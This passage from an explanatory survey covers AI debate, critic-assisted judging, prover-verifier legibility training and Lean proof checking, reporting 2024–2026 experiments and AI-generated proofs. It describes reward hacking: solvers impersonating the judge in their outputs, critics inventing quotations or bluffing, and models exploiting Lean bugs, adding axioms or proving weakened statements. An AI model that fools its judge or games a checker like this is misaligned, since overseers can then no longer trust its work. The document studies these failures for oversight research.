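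Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Their plan also relies on correcting the agent before its errors add up. If one bad action could be disastrous, retraining would come too late, and the developer would need evidence that the agent wasn't pretending to be honest during training.

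## Does debate give a better training signal in practice?

The theorems in the previous section assume debaters that play almost perfectly. Researchers have tested debate with real models in two ways. Most studies run debates between existing models and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. A few train models on the judge's verdicts, as the original proposal intended, and measure whether the models' answers improve. Success in the first kind of test doesn't guarantee success in the second, because a model in training has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge.

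### Early experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer to the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judge couldn't. The models could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the correct one of two answers.

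| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to win. The AI judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

In this test the judge lacked only the text, so a debater could win by quoting the decisive sentence. But the mathematician with the twenty-page proof has every page in front of her and still can't tell whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, code and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on the added tasks it had little or no advantage over letting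 the judge answer alone.

Consultancy was also a weak baseline, since the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, the judge believed it just as readily whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opposing debater made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

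Neither study trained models on the verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again with texts hidden from the judge. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, but training consultants produced no such gain.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. In the debate version, a strong model wrote an answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the strong model defended its own answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which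 the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 61% of answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100. The figures below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers.

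| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

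Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. About half of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from instructing the judge to distrust the model's defence and look for a counterexample itself. Without a critic, these instructions led the judge to overrule correct programs. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points.

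Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers, which is the kind of improvement that matters most for training. For the three successful pairs, the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Only a quarter to two fifths of the answers were wrong, so the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted) fell by much more, from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Opus. The judges rejected about as few correct answers as before.

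Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only under two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which was true of the three successful pairs but not of the other two. A further test supports this. The researchers replaced the larger pair's judge with the debaters' own model, which was much better at judging answers unaided, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

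The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one programming task, the code had to build a tree with a given total, but it accepted totals that no tree can have. A judge without a critic tried the examples in the problem statement and passed the code. In the debate, the critic named the smallest possible total, and the judge then worked out a new case on which the code failed. In another task, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic named that input, but the gpt-oss judge invented a line of code that handled it and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

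Such lapses were common in the unsuccessful pairs. There, the gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the successful pairs, that share stayed above 90% with a critic.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, as the researchers acknowledge, because it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and failed in two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. A single AI reviewer classified the judges' behaviour, and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

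The June update also weakens the case for the checking condition. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the researchers now suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the critic's verdict. If so, a developer could ask the stronger model directly whether the answer is right, but the judge is there because the developer doesn't fully trust that model. In these tests, the critic could agree with a correct answer and hadn't been trained with rewards for misleading anyone.

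A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because the judge accepts fewer answers. The researchers recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, which does not reward this bias, and the three successful pairs still gained 13 to 14 points. The update's new tests on mathematics are a better reason for caution. The gpt-oss pair scored 75.0 when the judge saw only the answer, 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy, so debate only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

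The table also shows that a single critique produced nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, and leaving the rebuttals out roughly halved the amount of text the models processed. In the tests on code, a second consultant defending its own separate answer didn't have the same effect. An independent check seems to matter more than extra argument, at least when the models aren't being trained to win.

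### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both sides in debates about competition-style mathematics problems:

1. As Alice, the model writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As Bob, it reads the solution and writes a short critique.
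3. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique. It decides eight separate times whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

The judge stayed fixed throughout. On its own it solved about 67% of the test problems, slightly more than the larger model did at first, but the larger model soon overtook it. During debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained one version of the model with the same judge but no Bob, and another with rewards from the answer key.

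| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Training with debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain was only two percentage points, and the 45% figure depends on a single run with the answer key. The researchers give a 99.9% probability that debate reached a higher peak than the judge alone, but they warn that this probability is too high because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

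Accuracy after the peak matters more, because on a task without known answers a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, while with debate it levelled off.

### How the judge changed during training

The judge's own weights never changed, but it became a worse guide as the model learned what it would accept. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If a share p of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share s of all answers, then

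MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s))),

where J is Youden's index. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 60 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.69, and so is the MCC. If the model then learns to win the judge over, so that it accepts 690 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.93 but the MCC falls to 0.33.

Training with the judge alone followed this pattern, with the reward rising while the MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

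With Bob present, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice didn't learn to impersonate the judge, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Slower training could explain part of the added stability, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. But it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak in MCC by itself.

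The researchers also found that a model's success at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its success at matching the answer key. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge may work on any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could then teach a model to use the same trick on every problem.

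Simpler remedies didn't work. Having the judge compare two solutions sped up reward hacking, and asking for short numbered steps lowered Alice's peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, critics that weren't trained alongside Alice did no better than the judge alone.

### When the critic fools the judge

In early runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and he won nearly every debate. The judge was biased towards long arguments. Khan and colleagues had already used word limits to guard against this bias in 2024. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the 2026 paper that Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no limit.

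The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of any critique that exceeded them. Results were similar at all three lengths. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

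The 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error. If a proof applies a theorem on page 13 where one of its conditions fails, the critic has to identify the theorem, name the condition and show why it fails there. A shorter critique might leave the judge unable to tell a real objection from a bluff.

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, whereas she has to anticipate every possible attack. He also gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects her answer, even if it is correct. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

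Bob's failure to argue honestly doesn't seem to come from an inability to recognise errors. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly in a separate test, he learned to do so reasonably well. He improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

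Developers may be able to tolerate some dishonesty from Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's critiques matter only through their effect on her. They compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. The case for tolerating his dishonesty holds as long as his attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones.

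### Weaker judges and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The model learned to fool this judge faster than the standard one. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With both, training against the weakened judge brought the model to almost the same accuracy as training against the standard judge with Bob's critique alone. Alice's reply did not help the standard judge.

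This supports the idea that debate matters most when the judge can't work out the answer, but the researchers had hoped for better debates. With the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied with accusations and capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when given both sides, so the exchange may have helped despite its tone.

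In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction in every version, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as before. The researchers call this a mild test because a model can drop an instruction more easily than a goal it acquired in earlier training.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, in which a weak judge became less reliable during debate training. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In one version, the critic endorsed the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than under consultancy.

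A judge can become less accurate overall and still help train a better model. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 42% of the judge's verdicts are right, but J is still 0.2, so GRPO would on average make correct solutions more common. The two studies therefore differ less on whether debate improves answers than on how it affects the judge.

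Several differences in design could explain the rest:

- **Length of critiques.** Wells and others allowed several hundred words. This is probably the most important difference, because the DeepMind team saw its own critic overwhelm the judge when it had no limit.
- **Strength of the judge.** Wells and others used Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, as one of their judges. The same behaviour developed more slowly with a stronger one. The DeepMind critic also bluffed more against a weakened judge.
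- **Difficulty of the problems.** The solver in the Wells experiment had nearly mastered the problems before training, and the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic whose reward depends on rejection has few real errors to find and more reason to invent some.

The Wells results come from a single random seed, so chance may also have played a part.

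A team at Arcadia Alignment questioned whether the critic needs training, and imitated the effect of training by selecting from many samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest reduced accuracy on programming tasks. Adding an ordinary critic largely prevented this. Selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's score, as training would, made almost no further difference.

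A reply from the solver raised accuracy on programming tasks and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs written in Lean. On those proofs, giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind team's finding that critics have to learn alongside Alice, but the two tests put different pressure on the critic. Selection can only choose among solutions the model would already have written. In reinforcement learning, the solver can gradually discover what a fixed critic overlooks and exploit it on every problem, so the critic may eventually need to keep learning too. Neither result is conclusive, because the DeepMind runs were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment couldn't rule out a small benefit from stronger critiques.

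One of Arcadia's examples also shows that a critique can win without being sound. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the simplest case, with two arms, the walk starts in the middle and has to reach both ends. It takes one step to reach an end, one to return and three more on average to reach the other end, which makes five. The formula gives six, so the program was wrong. The most effective critique claimed that the right answer was four, and the judge accepted this false claim and lowered its probability that the program was correct to zero.

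The debate protocol matters too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives even though the rewards followed the theory.

### What mathematics can show about tasks without known answers

Nearly all this evidence comes from problems with known answers, although developers would mainly want debate for problems without them. Known answers let researchers check whether a rising reward reflects better answers or just more skill at fooling the judge. Arcadia Alignment argues that a protocol that fails on such problems will almost certainly fail on less clear-cut ones. But success on them doesn't show that a protocol will work on the others, and several features of mathematics may make debate look better there than it would in other fields.

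The DeepMind judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, so it often had its own answer to compare with Alice's. A judge of a research plan or a safety report may not have one. The runs with the weakened judge are more informative about such cases because that judge had to rely on the debate, but each problem still had one right answer. On questions of value or strategy, a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

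People face the same difficulty. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. These conversations were one-sided, so an opponent might have helped, but people need a judge's help most when they are unsure.

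Grading only the final answer could also make debate look worse than it is. If Bob finds a flawed step in Alice's reasoning, her answer may still be right, and the judge has to solve the problem to find out, whereas someone checking a proof could stop at the flawed step. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic accept the decisive step of an argument without properly checking it. The argument's final answer happened to be correct, so this counted as a success under the answer key.

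The answer key used to score debates can be wrong. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and its later review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. On a task without an answer key, researchers would have struggled to tell whether the debate or the scoring had failed.

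On tasks without known answers, developers would also have to choose the rules of the debate without seeing how they affect accuracy. The DeepMind team could tell that a 150-word limit worked on mathematics problems because it had the answers. The team could reuse that limit on a task without answers, but a limit that suits short competition problems might exclude important critiques of a long report. If Bob began to win every debate, the team would have to work out whether he was fooling the judge or Alice's reports were bad.

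Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by training with small models and using a much stronger judge in place of ground truth. But a trick learned against a small judge may also fool the stronger one, and the test would then count the trick as an improvement. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against AI judges that reason before giving a verdict scored highly with a separate "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark.

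## Can the work be written in a form that is easier to check?

Debate adds an argument about an answer without changing the answer. Developers can also try to make the answer itself easier to check, either by training a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow or by asking for a formal proof in a language such as Lean.

### Training a model to write clearly

Rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't teach it to explain them. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

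To keep the solutions readable, the researchers used a prover-verifier game. One large model plays two roles. As the "helpful prover" it should write correct solutions that convince a verifier, and as the "sneaky prover" it should write wrong solutions that do the same. The verifier is a much smaller model, built in the main experiment with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It stands in for a person who is less capable than the model she is checking. Each round goes like this:

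1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a problem and one of its two roles, and writes a batch of solutions.
3. The verifier scores each solution, and a program compares the final answer with the key.
4. The prover learns from a reward that combines the two results.

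Let v be a solution's score minus the average for its batch. If v is positive, the reward is v when the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and −v when it doesn't. If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1. Suppose the helpful prover writes two correct solutions, one scoring 2 above the average and the other 1 below it. The clearer one gets a reward of 2 and the other gets −1, although both are correct. A wrong solution that scores 1.5 above the average gets a reward of −1.5 if the helpful prover wrote it and 1.5 if the sneaky prover did.

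Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Its early attempts contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might turn a single sentence into the wrong equation. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

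The verifier's size mattered. A verifier with a tenth of the usual computing power made training unstable. One as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it. The researchers also tried dropping the two roles and rewarding the model only for high scores. The verifier still became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no better than before. Both that comparison and the evidence on how well people spot the sneaky prover's errors come from a pilot study with design flaws.

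The method needs an answer key, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. For work that nobody can check, developers would have to hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would still write clearly. The experiment didn't test this, since it used only one set of school problems. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to rewrite the result for readers. This might avoid the legibility tax. It would also avoid pressure on the reasoning itself, because such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions.

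A reader can miss a wrong step even in a clear solution. A formal proof removes that risk, but a reader can still miss an error in the statement being proved.

### What Lean checks

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers a = 2k and b = 2m is even, a proof needs a number n with a + b = 2n, such as k + m, and must show that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). The kernel checks that each step correctly applies a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The check fails if the proof uses k + m + 1 instead. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with the word "sorry", and Lean can list every theorem that depends on such a gap.

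The kernel checks only the finished proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A model can guess, search at random or copy from elsewhere. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes this design as a natural fit for AI.

Lean is also close to an ideal source of reward, because it accepts almost no wrong proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning to search for Lean proofs. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

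The drawback of formal checking is that a proof with one missing step gets no more reward than nonsense. If every attempt at a hard theorem fails, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Splitting the theorem into smaller claims helps because each claim can pass or fail separately. In *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Lean confirms that the smaller claims together imply the theorem before any agent tries to prove them.

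### Loopholes and bugs

Most known failures have been in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command called "apply?" report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A model can also cheat by adding a claim as an axiom instead of proving it, or by using a command that relies on Lean's whole compiler instead of just the kernel. A tool called comparator blocks both tricks by allowing only axioms on an agreed list.

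The kernel can have bugs too. People found very few for many years, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a number of them in Lean and other proof checkers in 2026. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. But reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a bug without any deliberate attempt, because it reinforces whatever happens to pass. This could explain the DeepSeek proofs.

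The Lean community has responded by running proofs through several independently written checkers. A public collection now holds 36 of them. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false statement. A programmer can find a bug in a checker and fix it for good, which isn't true of an AI judge's errors. A proof can reasonably count as correct if several of these checkers have accepted it.

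### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a bank asks a model to prove that no withdrawal can overdraw an account. The model writes this theorem, in which b is the balance and w the withdrawal, and Lean accepts it:

```
theorem no_overdraft (b w : ℕ) : b - w ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le (b - w)
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 in ℕ as 0. The theorem is therefore true of every balance and every withdrawal, even a withdrawal of a million from an empty account, and proving it doesn't rule out overdrafts. The proof is correct, but the statement is wrong because it uses a kind of subtraction that the bank didn't mean.

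Contradictory assumptions, such as "n is greater than 5 and less than 3", are worse because any conclusion follows from them. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had this fault. It assumed that a pattern had no smaller period, but no pattern could satisfy this because the problem counted zero as a period, and every pattern has a period of zero.

Other mistakes make a statement false, so a model would waste time trying to prove it but could never produce a proof that passes. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

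Searching for proofs therefore favours statements that are too weak. Suppose a model translates 100 claims into Lean, getting 60 right, making 20 too weak and making 20 false. If it then proves 30% of the right ones, 90% of the weak ones and none of the false ones, Lean accepts 36 theorems, but only 18 are what people asked for. Getting 60% right is realistic for hard material. On 143 problems from theoretical computer science, nearly all the Lean code that Chen and colleagues' system wrote was valid, but only about 57–62% of the statements kept the original meaning. In their system, one agent writes and reviews the main statement, which then stays fixed while other agents look for a proof, so they cannot weaken it.

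Translating a large project can strip many of its statements of their meaning. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified C compiler from another proof language into Lean in six weeks. The first full audit found that 1,091 of the propositions had become just "True", which can be proved in one step. The team restored them before relying on any later checks.

### The audit of five benchmarks

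Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for mistakes like these in five widely used sets of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that flag suspicious statements and ran them on 13 published versions of the five sets, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings. The most common types were:

| What the program flagged | Findings |
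|---|---|
| Division that might be by zero, which Lean defines as zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction that might stop at zero, as in the bank example | 796 |
| Square roots, logarithms and similar functions that might fall outside their usual range | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that might drop a remainder | 538 |
| Unproved axioms | 199 |
| Statements with a counterexample | 79 |

The total is not a count of broken problems, because the same fault can appear in several versions of one set, and many warnings are harmless because the problem rules out the bad case in a way the program missed. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed about a third of them. Only 398 findings have a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, and half of those appear to be the unproved axioms, which are all in ProverBench. The audit is solid evidence that such benchmarks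 contain many faults, but it doesn't measure their error rate.

The faults can raise or lower a model's score. When the researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written, two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. But correcting statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the models' scores. If developers train a model on such a set, impossible statements waste attempts, and contradictory ones could reward the model for looking for contradictions instead of doing the mathematics.

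A weak statement can also mislead people about what a model has achieved. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on the list of Erdős problems by proving an easier version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

Programs that look for suspicious patterns can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also used language models to check. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. A model with those rates can help an expert decide where to look, but someone still has to dismiss about three false alarms for every real error.

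### How much is left for people to read

A person who trusts the checker can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which can save a lot of work. OpenAI released *Ten Advances*, a set of ten results, in August 2026, each with a complete Lean proof. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) found that the proofs take up 379 times as much text as the statements.

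The short part can still be hard to read. The statements rely on 218 definitions written for them, although Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains vetted definitions of many mathematical ideas. One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much an algebra reveals about the group it comes from. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions. Reading it takes an afternoon, but confirming that it expresses the conjecture could take days and requires someone who knows both the field and Lean. OpenAI's records list the project as "agent-reviewed".

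A critic soon claimed that the groups in the counterexample lack a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as an open dispute that the Lean proof couldn't settle. But they also report that the formal statement includes that property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it. An expert still needs to check whether the other definitions are right, including one that covers only a restricted class of spaces. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also calls for specialists to examine the results, but adds that people should test a criticism against the manuscript before counting it as evidence of an error.

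Authors can make the reading easier. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything a reader has to check into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole project. Some theorems don't allow this. Buzzard reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For the classification of the finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, the essential definitions fill about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones.

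He thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system could prove it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still pass.

AI can help with this reading too. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes using one model to translate Lean statements back into literal English and another to compare the result with the original conjecture. For *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, two AI reviewers examined each of 200 statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other tried to prove or refute it through a loophole in the wording.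 After a few repairs, the reviewers passed 139 statements without reservation and reported only minor problems in the other 61.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can fully verify that a formal statement matches an informal question. Proving the match would require a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check whether that version matches. Their argument shows that a proof checker can't certify meaning, but not that only people can judge the match, since a language model can also read an informal question. The model would still make mistakes, but it would have far less to read than the whole proof.

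### Two releases in 2026

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 show the value of Lean and how easily people can misread the label "checked in Lean". About half the manuscripts were unverified at release. The three papers that OpenAI later withdrew, all because of a sign error, had no Lean proof. But of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader would have to open the code to learn that it doesn't.

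A long list of checked lemmas can give a similar false impression. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean projects, scores the proof separately from the faithfulness of the statement. In one project, an AI agent had produced 21 theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, but none of them helped prove the main result, which was still unproved.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November passed a much stricter test. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and it governs how evenly the primes are spread. Eight days before Levent Alpöge released the proof, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean project. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four within a day:

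| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version. |
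| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Several checkers accepted it, two of which come with a proof that they can't accept a false one. |

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement in a journal more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. By contrast, OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, led to a dispute over whether its formal statement captures the original problem. A reader would therefore have had less reason to doubt what the 17-million-line proof establishes than what the Navier–Stokes proof does, though the latter is only about 230,000 lines long.

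Strange definitions inside a proof are harmless if the final statement doesn't use them. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examined such a worry about the Riemann archive by listing the exact theorem, its axioms and the definitions it depends on. An intermediate condition that is always true adds nothing to the argument, but the kernel has still checked that the conclusion follows.

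These checks take powerful computers. In September, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no ordinary paper with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody has understood it.

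DeMillo and Lipton, who compared OpenAI's October release to industrial pollution, were already criticizing mechanical proofs in 1979. With Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. In their view, a long mechanical proof can't earn the same trust because nobody does any of this with it.

In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human understands the proof or can take responsibility for it. It also said that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. The statement came out a few hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make an argument that doesn't depend on doubting the proof's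 correctness. They say a proof has always been something a mathematician could in principle check without having to trust anyone else, and that it should carry ideas people can share.

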